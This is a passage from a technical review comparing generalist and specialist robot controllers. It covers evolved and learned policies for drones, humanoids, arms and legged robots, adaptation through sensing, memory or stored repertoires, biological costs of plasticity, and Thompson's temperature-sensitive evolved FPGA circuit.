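Leopardi and colleagues offer several reasons. If either specialist works badly, the pair works badly. The pair must also find and grasp each object twice instead of once, and finding and grasping seem to be the hard part of the job. Finally, the robots had evolved alone, so a specialist that strayed into its partner's area received sensor readings it had never encountered.

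The specialists may also have had too easy a start. A dropper began beside the objects and could score by driving in circles, which let weak strategies survive. The generalists did not score reliably for about 30 generations, but they had to become competent to score at all.

Leopardi and colleagues describe the comparison as one with a fixed evaluation budget, but only the number of tests per controller was equal, at 10,000 per run. A dropper and a collector together therefore had twice as many tests as a generalist. But a generalist's test lasted four minutes and a specialist's only one, so the generalist had twice as much simulated time as the two specialists combined. A generalist took about ten days of computing time, and a pair of specialists took about four.

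They also ran only three evolutions of each behaviour, too few to tell a general weakness of specialists from a few unlucky runs. Other studies they cite found that teams of specialists usually do better than uniform teams. One of these studies gave the robots ready-made basic movements, and the specialised teams that evolved did not revert to generalist behaviour.

Leopardi and colleagues studied division of labour, not breadth of conditions. All the robots worked in the same arena, and the specialists differed in which part of the job they did. The subtraction used for walkers doesn't apply, because Leopardi and colleagues did not test the generalists at dropping or collecting alone. A dropper's home condition also includes a competent collector, which it never had while evolving. Evolving the two together might remove much of the specialists' disadvantage. Leopardi and colleagues plan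 to test larger budgets in a faster simulator.

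## Learned robot policies compared with specialists

Several groups of roboticists have recently compared generalist and specialist controllers trained for the same machines, which were racing drones, humanoid robots and robot arms. The specialist usually does somewhat better on its own track, robot or task, while the generalist does far better on others. A short further round of training on one condition typically turns the generalist into a specialist that does at least as well as one trained from scratch. One generalist matched its specialists on their own tasks, but it had learned partly from recordings of those specialists.

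### The gap at home

Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained one controller to race a small drone through the gates of any track. The controller receives the drone's orientation and speed, its own previous command, and the positions of the next two gates. It sets the thrust and rate of turn. In simulation it practised on up to 96 tracks at once. When its reward on a track levelled off, the program usually replaced that track with a new one, making about 3,000 replacements in total.

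They also trained a specialist for each of four tracks designed by people, with the same inputs and the same 500 million steps of practice. The generalist had never flown these four tracks. The average lap times were:

| Track | Specialist, simulated | Generalist, simulated | Generalist, real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure8 | 2.55 s | 2.94 s | 3.27 s |
| BigS | 4.10 s | 4.51 s | 4.63 s |
| Kidney | 2.34 s | 3.20 s | 3.51 s |
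| SplitS | 4.70 s | 5.14 s | 5.28 s |

The specialists were faster than the generalist on all four tracks. Green and colleagues report an average gap of 14.52% of the generalist's lap time. As a share of the specialist's lap time, the gap averages 18% and ranges from 9% on SplitS to 37% on Kidney.

The generalist and the specialists had equal total training budgets, but the generalist had far fewer steps per track. The specialists stopped improving after about 25 million steps, well before their training ended. The generalist trained for roughly 160,000 steps per track, and never on the tracks in the table. The gap therefore combines the effect of training on many tracks with the effect of flying an unfamiliar one. Some of it may also arise because the generalist sees only two gates ahead, while a specialist that has flown the same track for millions of steps can choose its line through one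 gate to suit the third or fourth.

On SplitS, Green and colleagues also compared the generalist with two controllers that do not learn, MPCC and its successor MPCC++. Both repeatedly calculate the best path ahead from a mathematical model of the drone, and an engineer tunes their settings for each track. Using the same drone model, the generalist finished in 5.42 seconds, compared with 5.67 for MPCC and 5.38 for MPCC++. That is within 1% of MPCC++, without any tuning for the track. The learned specialists are the harder test of how much performance a generalist gives up. Matching training compute is not meaningful for MPCC and MPCC++, because they do their calculating in flight.

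Humanoid robots differ in weight, proportions and number of joints. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one controller to make such robots walk, turn, crouch and lean on command, using simulated random variants of a single robot, the Unitree G1. The variants had stretched body parts, altered masses, rearranged hip joints and some other joints locked, which left between 12 and 32 working joints. The controller has 32 slots, one for each possible joint, and a missing joint's slot contains a zero.

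Xue and colleagues then tested the controller in simulation on 12 existing humanoids, weighing 18 to 66 kilograms and standing 0.95 to 1.8 metres tall. They compared it with a specialist for each robot, trained with the team's earlier method. The generalist reached about 85% of the specialists' return, the total reward over a trial. They do not state how much training each specialist received, so the 15% gap may not have been measured with equal amounts of training.

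Return adds up many rewards and penalties, and the separate measurements are less one-sided. On average, the generalist missed the commanded forward speed by 0.084 metres per second, 40% more than the specialists' 0.060. But its error in pelvis tilt was about 30% smaller, at 0.097 radians against 0.138. The gap also varied from robot to robot. On the G1, the template for all the training bodies, the generalist followed the commanded speed slightly better than the specialist did. On the Booster T1, which is nearly as heavy as the G1 and a little shorter, the generalist's speed error was three times the specialist's.

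The gap was smallest in Korniak and colleagues' study of simulated robot arms, where the single-task controllers did slightly better than the generalist. Both started from π0.5, a trained controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements and succeeded on about 30% of the training tasks. Each task was to pick up a particular object in a particular room. In each of ten rounds, the robot made 20 attempts per task, whether it was training on one task or on many.

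The specialists might lead because they took 2.9 times as many gradient steps as the joint run on 16 tasks. Their lead was larger on LIBERO, another set of simulated tasks with less in common.

### Away from home

Green and colleagues flew every drone controller 25 times on each of 40 new tracks. The generalist succeeded in 69.8% of its flights, and the specialists succeeded in none. An earlier generalist from the same laboratory, Environment as Policy, succeeded 2.4% of the time. On the three human-designed tracks that it could finish, its laps took about 60% longer than the new generalist's. A version of the new generalist that steered using camera images and some measurements of its own motion succeeded 60.8% of the time.

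The specialists seem to have memorised a path. Green and colleagues added a gate on a specialist's existing path, and the specialist crashed after passing it. A specialist trained on the BigS track turned right at the first gate of the Kidney track, as BigS had required, and also crashed.

Thirty-one of the 40 new tracks came from the generator that made the training tracks, so most of the test used new tracks from the training distribution. People designed the other nine. Green and colleagues have not tested very different kinds of track, moving gates or unfamiliar obstacles. On a real drone, the generalist flew all four tracks in the table without crashing, and its laps averaged about 7% slower than in simulation. The drone got its position from a motion-capture system in the room, and a nearby computer ran the controller.

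The humanoid controller kept all 12 robots upright in simulation. It also controlled seven real robots, including two versions of the G1, without failing any task. Xue and colleagues did not test specialists on the real machines, so the 15% gap is known only from simulation. When they varied the training bodies by treating each body part as a simple box, a common shortcut that can give a part an impossible distribution of mass, the controller worked on only a few of the robots.

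Korniak and colleagues tested controllers separately on familiar objects in new rooms and on new objects. Training on one task improved success in new rooms modestly at best and made the controller worse at picking up new objects. Training on many tasks raised success over the starting controller by up to 58 percentage points in new rooms and 39 points on new objects. All the tests were simulated and involved picking things up.

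### Turning a generalist into a specialist

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing controller, usually on a narrower set of conditions. Green and colleagues fine-tuned the drone generalist on one track at a time. It reached its final speed in about 23% of the training iterations needed by a specialist trained from scratch, and its laps were at least as fast as the specialist's.

The 23% figure does not include the 500 million steps used to train the generalist. If a specialist needs about 25 million steps from scratch, starting from the generalist saves about 19 million steps per track, so it would take about 26 tracks to make up for the generalist's training. A team that races on four tracks would save computing time by training four specialists from scratch, unless it also wanted a controller for tracks it had not yet seen.

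The fine-tuned drone has the same network as the generalist, but it only has to fly one track, so its speed does not show that one network could fly every track that fast. Fine-tuning shows that the generalist had learned flying skills that carry over to a single track.

As with the digital organisms in Avida, the original humanoid specialists were not the best possible. After fine-tuning on one robot, the generalist earned about 10% more return than that robot's specialist, and got there sooner. The original generalist reached only about 77% of this best known return (85 divided by 110), so comparing it with the original specialists understated how much return it lost by being general. The extra 10% may come partly from the newer training method, because two other controllers for many humanoids matched the specialists, but did not beat them, after the same kind of fine-tuning.

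A generalist can also help to train a much smaller network. Large general-purpose controllers respond slowly, which is a drawback in tasks that need quick corrections, such as inserting a connector. In *FIERCE*, Tan, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained compact specialists to put a peg in a hole and stack cups with a real robot arm. Each specialist first learned to copy recorded successes, which can come from a generalist's own runs, and then improved through reinforcement learning over 300 attempts per task. The rewards were based on a separate large network's estimates of how far each attempt had progressed and how likely it was to fail. Once trained, the specialists run without this network or the generalist.

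| Controller | Peg in hole | Cup stacking |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 as supplied | 40% | 50% |
| π0.5 fine-tuned on successful attempts | 78% | 82% |
| Compact specialist, copying only | 30% | 38% |
| Compact specialist after reinforcement learning | 91% | 93% |

On the same computer, the compact specialist took about 22 milliseconds to turn an observation into an action, compared with 94 for π0.5. Both figures are from the slow end of the range. The difference comes mainly from the size of the networks and should hold in other tasks.

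The difference in success is harder to interpret. The fine-tuned π0.5 learned only by imitating successful attempts, while the compact specialist also learned from its failures, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of breadth from that of the training method. Tan and colleagues trained each controller once, did not equalise the total data or computing, and tested only the two tasks the specialists had trained on. Their result shows that a small specialist can be better and faster than a fine-tuned generalist on a narrow job, but not that π0.5 would lose after equally thorough training.

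Specialising a controller can take away abilities it already had. Green and colleagues trained one drone controller on the four tracks in turn, for 125 million steps each. It learned every track, but each time training moved on, its success on the earlier tracks fell to zero and never recovered, a failure that machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In the arm experiments, Korniak and colleagues compared updating all of π0.5 with updating only the part that produces movements. Both versions trained on 64 tasks by imitating their own successes. On the trained tasks and in new rooms, the full update's success rate was more than 12 percentage points higher than the partial update's. But on new objects, the full update lowered success by 10.6 points from its level before training, while the partial update lowered it by 2.2 points.

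An engineer can avoid the loss by keeping the original generalist and storing a fine-tuned copy for each job. Since October 2026, Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, has let customers upload data, fine-tune its latest models and run them on their own robots over the internet.

### A generalist that matched its specialists

Physical Intelligence has also produced the strongest evidence that a generalist can match specialists at their own tasks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., 2026) describes a controller with about five billion weights and compares it on real robots with the company's own specialists, called π*0.6. The company had made these by fine-tuning an earlier general-purpose model through reinforcement learning, separately for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. The same π0.7 model did all of these jobs without task-specific training, with success rates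 similar to the specialists'. It also completed more successful attempts per hour in box building and the harder laundry task.

Ai and colleagues found much the same in tasks such as peeling vegetables and replacing a bin bag, where π0.7 closely matched specialists that had learned by imitating demonstrations. π0.7 also equalled or beat specialists in tasks that required it to remember what it had seen.

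Physical Intelligence's own summary, *π0.7* (2026), attributes the result to "distilling" the experience that the specialists generated during their reinforcement learning, meaning that the model learned partly from recordings of their attempts. When Ai and colleagues left out all recordings of robots running on their own, the model did worse on every task for which they had a reinforcement-learning specialist.

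The generalist had far greater resources than the specialists, including the benefit of their practice, a newer design and a much wider collection of data. A specialist built on π0.7 with the same recordings might be even better, but Ai and colleagues did not include one in the comparison. A single network still performed all these jobs about as well as the specialists, which is evidence that generality does not force a loss of performance at that level of skill. But the result does not show that a company could skip the specialists and train the generalist directly.

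π0.7's success rate was often above 90% on tasks from its training data and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot. In one test it folded shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which the company had collected no laundry data, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who had folded shirts with the smaller robot but never with these arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they steered the arms remotely.

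Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data they cannot be sure which tasks are new. Physical Intelligence collected no recordings of a robot cooking with an air fryer, for example, but its researchers later found two recordings of a robot closing one.

### Why sharing can outweigh interference

Tasks that share a network can interfere with one another, but practice on one can also improve another when they need similar skills. *Acrobotics* (Gagné-Labelle, Atanassov and Havoutis, 2025) gives the example of a four-legged robot that jumps onto a box or leaps over a gap, two movements that need similar coordination of the legs. Engineers often train a specialist for each movement and use a program to switch between them, but then each specialist has to learn that coordination separately.

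Gagné-Labelle and colleagues trained a single controller in simulation on eight kinds of terrain, and it completed over 99% of test courses. The only controller they compared it with came from the first training stage of a method designed for a different robot, and that controller completed no courses. The experiment therefore gives little support for their claim that the single controller rivals specialists.

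A small calculation shows when sharing should win. Suppose that engineers must find the best value of one setting, such as the force of a push, for each of many robots. The best values differ between robots by a standard deviation of 1. Each trial on a robot reveals its best value with a random error of standard deviation 10. The engineers can average each robot's trials separately, or use one average for all the robots. They can also start from the shared average and move it towards the robot's own results by the statistically ideal amount. The typical errors are:

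| Trials per robot | Separate value for each robot | One value for all robots | Shared value, adjusted to each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.45 |

Using one value for all the robots is an extreme case of interference, since no robot gets the value that suits it. But a shared value works better than separate values when trials are scarce, because averaging over many robots removes nearly all of the random error. If σ is the error of a single trial, n is the number of trials per robot, and τ is the spread of the best values, the shared value is better until n is large enough that σ²/n falls below τ². The adjusted value is the best in every row, and its advantage over separate values shrinks with more trials.

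The columns roughly correspond to a specialist trained from scratch, a generalist that treats every condition alike, and a fine-tuned generalist. The bottom row covers simulated drones, which can practise almost without limit, and there the specialists outperform the generalist in their own conditions. Attempts on a physical robot are slow and expensive, which makes shared data more valuable. The calculation does not include the way variety can help a search that would otherwise get stuck.

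A real generalist can also do better than the middle column, because it often knows which robot or task it has and can respond differently to each. Ai and colleagues tested how much such information matters when the training data vary in quality. They sorted human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, and trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. For each set, they trained one model with labels for the speed, quality and mistakes of each demonstration, and one without.

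The labelled models kept improving as the data grew, even though each addition lowered the average quality. Without labels, adding the poorer demonstrations could make the model worse. The unlabelled data pairs similar shirts with quick, slow, careful and clumsy movements, and the model learns something like a blend of them. With labels, it can learn from a clumsy attempt how cloth behaves without copying the clumsiness. When the robot runs, the operators ask for the highest quality, no mistakes and a faster time than about 85% of the recorded attempts. The labels therefore remove a disadvantage caused by missing information during training.

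The kind of variety in the data matters as well as the amount. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks, their model became much worse at short tasks it had not seen. Removing a random fifth did much less harm. Korniak and colleagues found that practice with more objects helped with new objects and new rooms, while practice with one object in more rooms barely helped with new objects. A new object usually requires a different grip, whereas a new room mostly changes what the cameras see.

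Transfer also depended on how closely new objects resembled those used in training. In the arm experiments, practice with spatulas helped the robot pick up knives, which need a similar grip. With wine bottles, the result also depended on the learning method. One method left π0.5 unchanged and trained a second network to choose the most promising of 32 proposed movements. Its success rate with wine bottles rose from 24% to 44% when the training set grew from 64 to 144 tasks and gained bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. Another method changed π0.5 itself and did better on most measures, but it succeeded with wine bottles only 12% of the time, well below the controller it started from. The bottles were unlike most of the objects it had practised on, and the changes that helped with those objects evidently made it worse at handling bottles.

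Shared data can help a specialist too. Tan and colleagues normally trained their evaluator on recordings of many other tasks before adapting it to the peg or the cups. When they skipped this broad training, the finished specialists' success rate fell from 91% to 74% with the peg and from 93% to 81% with the cups.

Sharing helps less when the tasks have little in common. On LIBERO, where the tasks differ more than in the picking-up experiments, Korniak and colleagues saw no comparable gains on new tasks, only differences in how much the controllers forgot. Greater differences between tasks correspond to a larger τ in the calculation above. If the best values had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 1, separate values would beat the shared one after only four trials per robot.

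## Experiments that let a controller sense, remember or switch

During training, the labels on π0.7's laundry recordings gave the model information about the attempts it was copying. A controller can also get information about its situation while it runs. If part of the cost of generality comes from not knowing the current condition, as in the two-floor example, that part should shrink when the controller can measure the condition, infer it from recent experience, or try several stored behaviours and keep the best one.

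### Settings chosen by a measurement

In gain scheduling, a long-established engineering method, the engineer tunes a simple controller separately at several operating points and stores the settings in a table. While the machine runs, the controller measures a variable such as speed and looks up the matching settings.

Suppose an aircraft's controller moves a surface on the tail in proportion to the error in pitch. The force of the air on that surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so a given movement has four times as much effect at 200 metres per second as at 100. If the right setting is 4 degrees per degree of error at 100 metres per second, it is 1 at 200. A controller with a fixed setting of 2 is half as strong as it should be at the lower speed and twice as strong at the higher one. A schedule that stores both settings performs as well at each speed as a specialist tuned for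 it, so it loses no performance at those two speeds by being a generalist.

The controller has to interpolate between the stored points. At 150 metres per second, a straight line between the two settings gives 2.5, but the right value is about 1.8. A third entry in the table would fix this. A faulty sensor is more dangerous. If the speed reading sticks at 100 while the aircraft flies at 200, the controller reacts four times too strongly, which is worse than the fixed compromise. The engineer must also know in advance which variable matters and have a sensor for it, but few robots can measure how slippery the next patch of floor is.

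### A selector over several specialists

A selector applies the same idea to whole controllers. In *Learning Terrain-Specialized Policies for Adaptive Locomotion in Challenging Environments*, Angarola, Affonso and Becker (2025) trained five specialists for a simulated four-legged robot, one each for flat ground, oily flat ground, waves, boxes and stepping stones. They also trained a generalist on all five terrains. The robot had no camera, so every controller used the last 15 readings of joint positions, speeds and tilt.

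They first compared each specialist with the generalist on the specialist's own terrain, using 1,681 commands, each a combination of forward speed and turning rate. Nearly two thirds of these commands lay outside the training range. The table gives the share of commands that each controller followed with an error below a threshold.

| Terrain | Generalist, error below 0.5 | Specialist, error below 0.5 | Generalist, error below 0.25 | Specialist, error below 0.25 |
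|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 93.1% | 94.7% | 80.4% | 90.1% |
| Oily flat | 47.1% | 77.9% | 31.9% | 65.9% |
| Waves | 66.8% | 76.2% | 47.5% | 58.3% |
| Boxes | 76.6% | 84.7% | 54.0% | 69.0% |
| Stepping stones | 84.3% | 90.6% | 66.7% | 76.4% |

On flat ground the two controllers were close at the looser threshold, but at the stricter one the specialist led by 9.7 points, the same lead it had on stepping stones. Angarola and colleagues argue that a robot that can't see the terrain has to move as if the worst case were possible. That would explain both the small loss of precision on easy ground and the much larger loss on oil, where a gait that suits dry ground slips.

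The second test used a 65-metre track made of thirteen segments of different terrain. At each moment the simulator gave the selector the true terrain type, and the selector ran the matching specialist.

| Commanded speed | Generalist finished | Selector with specialists finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 76% | 96% |
| 1.0 m/s | 92% | 88% |
| 1.5 m/s | 96% | 84% |
| 2.0 m/s | 40% | 76% |
| 2.5 m/s | 4% | 44% |

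Overall the selector finished 77.6% of runs and the generalist 61.6%. The percentages at each speed are all multiples of four, which suggests 25 runs per speed. If so, the generalist led by one run at 1.0 metre per second and by three at 1.5, and either lead could be chance. Only the two fastest speeds show a clear difference. The specialists may also have struggled to cross from one segment to the next, since each had trained on only one terrain.

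The comparison doesn't isolate the value of information. The five specialists together have five times as many weights as the generalist and, if each trained for as long as the generalist, five times as much training. A generalist that received the same terrain label would have separated these effects, but Angarola and colleagues did not train one. Their selector also could not choose the wrong specialist, because the simulator supplied the correct terrain label. They leave removing this help and testing on the physical robot to future work.

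### Memory that infers a hidden condition

A controller without a suitable sensor can often infer the machine's condition from how the machine responds to commands. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to do this for a 68-kilogram four-legged robot whose motors can suddenly lose power. During training in simulation, a second network, the critic, evaluated the controller's actions. The critic received everything the simulator could supply, including which motors were dead, and compressed it into a short code. The controller received only the robot's own recent readings, and part of its training rewarded it for reproducing the critic's code from them. After training, the controller runs without the critic and estimates the code 50 times per second.

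Gravina and colleagues then trained the same controller with histories of one to seven readings. Most of the improvement came from adding a single past reading, taken 20 milliseconds earlier, and longer histories added little. A dead motor shows up quickly because the joint stops following its commands. But the controller also has no direct reading of joint speed, which it can estimate from two successive joint positions. Some of the gain may therefore come from knowing how fast the legs are moving rather than from detecting faults.

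Other conditions take longer to detect. In *Gated Memory Policy* (2026), a robot has to slide an object so that it stops between two lines, without knowing the friction. No reading taken before the first push could have helped, but the paper reports that a controller with memory of its earlier attempts could use how far the object had gone to adjust the speed of its next push. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a single controller for many legged and wheeled robots that also uses a long memory to improve as it operates.

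A long memory can also make a controller worse. In *Gated Memory Policy*, a standard controller that received 120 past steps did significantly worse than the same kind of controller with 16 past steps or none when the current view already contained everything the robot needed. Extra inputs, even accurate ones, give a learner more accidental patterns to fit, and it may rely on them where they no longer hold.

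The most direct comparison between an adaptive generalist and a specialist comes from drones. In *RAPTOR*, Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) trained 1,000 specialists in simulation, each for a different randomly generated drone, and then trained a single small network to imitate them all. This network has a memory of 16 numbers that it updates at every step, and it receives no description of the drone it is flying. A controller without memory would have to choose actions that are safe for the weakest drone in the range, even when flying an agile one.

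The network flew ten real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. One of them, a small drone called the Crazyflie, was on average 0.19 metres off a fast figure-eight path. A controller trained specifically for that drone in other work averaged 0.17 metres. Counting only horizontal error, the figures were 0.19 and 0.15. Two other neural controllers tested on the same path had larger errors than the adaptive network, at 0.23 and 0.25 metres.

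Eschmann and colleagues checked that the memory holds information about the drone. A linear formula applied to the memory's 16 numbers predicted the ratio of thrust to weight, accounting for 95% of the variation between simulated drones. The estimate was roughly right almost immediately and improved during the flight. In one test they switched the network on in mid-air, with its memory blank and the drone moving at 4.5 metres per second, and the drone recovered.

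The remaining gap of 0.02 to 0.04 metres has several possible causes. The imitating network has only 2,084 weights, while each of its teachers has about 55 times as many, and the better-performing specialist was trained by a different method. Eschmann and colleagues think the main limit on fast paths is that their network gets no information about where the path goes next, but the specialist lacked that information too, so this cannot explain the gap.

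### Searching a repertoire after damage

Some changes are too drastic for a controller to infer its way out of. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, which *Nature* published in 2015, gave a six-legged robot a large stock of gaits to search after an injury. The method has an offline stage and an online one:

1. In simulation, a program sorts gaits by how much of the time each of the six legs touches the ground. With five possible values per leg, this gives 15,625 types of gait. The program searches for the fastest gait of each type, and ended with about 13,000 gaits.
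2. The robot carries this map of gaits and predicted speeds. It treats every prediction as uncertain, because it has not tried the gait on the real machine.
3. When its speed drops, the robot picks a gait that is promising or informative, tries it, and measures the speed.
4. It corrects the prediction for that gait and for similar ones, so one bad result with a broken leg lowers the estimates for many gaits that lean on the same leg.
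5. It stops when a gait it has tried reaches 90% of the best speed that the map still predicts. If the best remaining prediction is 0.25 metres per second, a measured 0.23 is enough.

Cully and colleagues damaged a walking robot by shortening one leg, cutting that leg's power, removing it, or removing two legs. The damage slowed a standard hand-designed gait from 0.24 metres per second to between 0.03 and 0.05. After searching the map, which typically took about a minute and eight trials, the robot walked at 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second. An ordinary search over the gait's 36 settings, instead of over the map, found no working gait.

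The researchers did not train a specialist for each injury, so the results show recovery but not what a controller loses by being a generalist. The results do measure the burden of adapting by trial, which, as on the two floors, matters most when the job is short or a mistake can't be undone.

### An archive that has to notice the change

The hexapod adapts to one injury and keeps no record of earlier ones. Vicco Zarate and Vicco (2026), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory*, built the Evolutionary Neuroplastic Agent, which stores what worked and has to detect when old conditions return. It evolves small networks and archives copies of successful ones under the physics in which they succeeded. It identifies the physics with simple models that predict the machine's next movement. When the current model's predictions start to fail, the system checks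 whether another stored model fits better, and creates a new entry if none does.

In the main experiment the system learned to balance a pole on a cart under three combinations of gravity and pole, named after Mars, Jupiter and Earth, one after another. It received no signal when they changed. Vicco Zarate and Vicco then froze all the networks and tested the system on those three and two new ones. During the test it could only choose which archived network to use, based on the motion it observed and the scores it got. They compared it with standard learners that train a single network, giving each the same number of practice steps. The average scores, out of 500, were:

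| Controller | Mars | Jupiter | Earth | Neptune (new) | Brown dwarf (new) | Successful episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, PPO | 488 | 22 | 498 | 498 | 380 | 73.8% |
| Single network, SAC | 496 | 52 | 500 | 500 | 394 | 74.5% |
| Archive with selection | 480 | 461 | 498 | 493 | 382 | 83.9% |

The archive's advantage comes entirely from Jupiter. The single networks had learned Jupiter well, then forgot it while training on Earth, just as the drone controller forgot its earlier tracks. This forgetting depends on the order of training, and practising on all three environments in rotation might have prevented it without an archive. In the other environments, one fixed network scored about as well as the archive or slightly better, although it received no measurement of gravity or pole length.

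Choosing the right specialist mattered as much as having one. With the selection rule in the table, the system succeeded in 83.2% of episodes in a separate set of 30 runs. Vicco Zarate and Vicco replaced that rule with a simpler one that identified the environment and then used the network with the best stored record for it. Success fell to 59.2%, no better than a version without an archive (63.3%). The stored records were unreliable because the system had scored its networks at different times against different standards. The original rule could drop a network that kept failing.

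Recognition also failed on the brown dwarf, a new environment with about twice Jupiter's gravity. The system never matched it to a stored environment and declared an average of 16 changes there when at most one was real. After each false alarm, it discarded what it had learned about which network to use.

The same kind of detector failed on a simulated two-legged runner because it tended to report a change in physics whenever the robot changed its gait. Vicco Zarate and Vicco replaced it with one that uses a fixed sequence of 64 test movements, which the robot performs at the end of every episode, so that differences in the response come from the environment. The new detector met their accuracy target in 29 of 30 benchmark runs, while the old one met it in none. The test takes 6.4% as many steps as an episode and requires the robot to return to a standard starting position, which is easy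 in a simulator but often impossible outside one.

The runner results also show that remembering specialists helps little if they perform poorly. The archive kept nearly everything it had learned, while SAC lost most of its ability on heavy, rough ground, where it scored 1,301 to the archive's 2,417. But on the last environment SAC had trained on, it scored 10,146 to the archive's 1,773. The archive's evolved networks were much smaller than SAC's, and it used most of its practice steps to test candidates.

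### Costs of plasticity in organisms and machines

Biologists have long expected flexible organisms to be at some disadvantage. In 1998 DeWitt, Sih and Wilson divided the disadvantages into costs, which reduce an organism's fitness even when it produces the right trait, and limits, which stop it from producing the right trait at all. *Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity* (Murren, Auld and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with water fleas that can grow a spine on the head as a defence. One type always grows a long spine, and another grows one only when it detects predators. If both grow 800-micrometre spines but the flexible type leaves fewer offspring, the difference in offspring is a cost of plasticity. If the flexible type can grow only a 700-micrometre spine, that is a limit.

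The expected costs of plasticity have been hard to find. Murren and colleagues cite a survey of 536 tests that found 262 results in each direction and 12 at zero, as would be expected if plasticity had no effect on fitness. About 20% of results in each direction were statistically significant, more than chance would predict, which they attribute partly to unpublished null results and small samples. They expect the machinery for sensing and responding to have little cost in most organisms. In one experiment they describe, five populations of a soil bacterium spent 6,000 generations in conditions where forming spores brought no benefit. All five lost the ability, but in four of them mutation alone could explain the loss, without any benefit from losing it.

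Yet *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs* cites a survey in which about half of plant traits showed no significant plasticity. Some costs of plasticity may be hidden because well-fed individuals can be both flexible and highly fit, just as a lizard's overall condition can hide a trade-off in speed. Murren and colleagues think diluted selection is the more important obstacle to plasticity, which would make a flexible generalist's lag mainly a historical cost.

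The adaptive drone controller uses less than a tenth of the computing power available on even the smallest drones, which supports the idea that the machinery for adapting can need few resources. Delay is a more serious problem for both machines and organisms. Murren and colleagues single out learning as a form of plasticity with clear disadvantages, because an inexperienced animal spends time and energy on behaviours that don't work, and learning requires a larger brain. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* adds that adjustment can become harder as an organism grows, since it has less time and fewer resources left. Mosquitofish acclimate over weeks, which would be too slow for a sudden cold spell.

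The pole-balancing archive has a similar delay. It picks a network only once per episode, so it may use the wrong one for the first episode after the environment changes. Each test environment lasted 200 episodes, so failing the first lowers success by only half a percentage point. If conditions changed every five episodes, it would lower success by 20 points.

Misleading cues can make adjusting worse than not adjusting. Langerhans and DeWitt (2002) found that freshwater snails alter their shells in response to sunfish in general, including species that don't eat snails, so they can bear the drawbacks of a defence without any benefit. The runner's detector similarly mistook a strong head wind for the ordinary Earth environment in all 20 runs, and the archive's score in that wind was half its score on Earth.

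In *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026), experimenters replaced a robot's memory partway through a task with the memory of an attempt at the opposite target, leaving everything else, including the current camera view, unchanged. Success fell to 0 out of 48 for each controller they tested, with every attempt going to the wrong target. Early in the task, the robot's movements did not yet show which target it would choose, so an observer would have noticed the error late.

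The drones had a milder problem of the same kind. Some of them bobbed up and down, and Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the motion in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. The network estimates a drone's thrust from how its speed changes after each command, so late readings distort its estimates of both thrust and velocity. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes a related problem in training data. An action that was right for a robot with a heavy load becomes a wrong example if the recording omits the load, so the survey recommends storing the controller's estimate of conditions such as load alongside each action.

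### How much of the cost is informational

To measure the informational part of the cost, an experiment must compare a specialist, a generalist without information about the condition, and the same generalist with that information, all given equal practice. None of these robot experiments includes all three. Gravina and colleagues compared the same controller with and without memory, but had no specialist for each fault. Eschmann and colleagues had a specialist but no generalist without memory, and Angarola and colleagues gave the terrain information only to the specialists.

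The evidence still suggests that missing information causes a large part of the generalist's loss when the right action depends strongly on something the robot cannot see. The walking generalist's biggest loss was on oil, and the drone network came within about 12% of a specialist's total tracking error even though the machines it flew differed 75-fold in weight. When one behaviour suits every condition, as on Mars and Earth in the pole task, extra information helps little.

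The remaining losses are easier to attribute to particular causes than to a general penalty for breadth. Some come from the time a controller needs to identify its condition, some from identifying it wrongly, and some from conditions outside those it trained on. Eschmann and colleagues tested their network in a simulator they had not used for training, where the drone's thrust was 12 times its weight, compared with at most 5 times for the training drones. The network kept the drone stable, but with a substantial error in height. When they capped the thrust at 5 times the weight, the drone followed the path very well.

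## Controllers in the physical world

Eschmann and colleagues could find out why their network flew badly because they could cap the drone's thrust in simulation. Engineers don't control the conditions that physical machines meet, and often learn which ones matter only when something fails.

### A circuit that fitted one corner of one chip

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) evolved an electronic circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose components and connections a computer can quickly rearrange. The circuit had to tell two tones apart by giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An evolutionary program bred 50 designs at a time, loaded each onto a 10 × 10 corner of the chip, and scored its response to five seconds of tones. The 5,000 generations took two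 to three weeks.

The task would be easy with a clock, because the circuit could count ticks during each wave of the tone. Thompson provided no clock, and a signal crosses one of the chip's cells in a few billionths of a second, while each wave lasts a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of a second. Evolution still found a circuit whose output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and only 32 of the 100 cells contributed to it. Some of those 32 had no path of connections to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson fixed their values. He suggested that they affected neighbouring cells through the power supply or electromagnetic effects.

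During evolution the chip's temperature stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, the output for one tone dropped out for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the other tone flickered. The circuit could measure time only by the speed of its own components, which changes with temperature, so warming or cooling the chip moved the boundary between "high tone" and "low tone".

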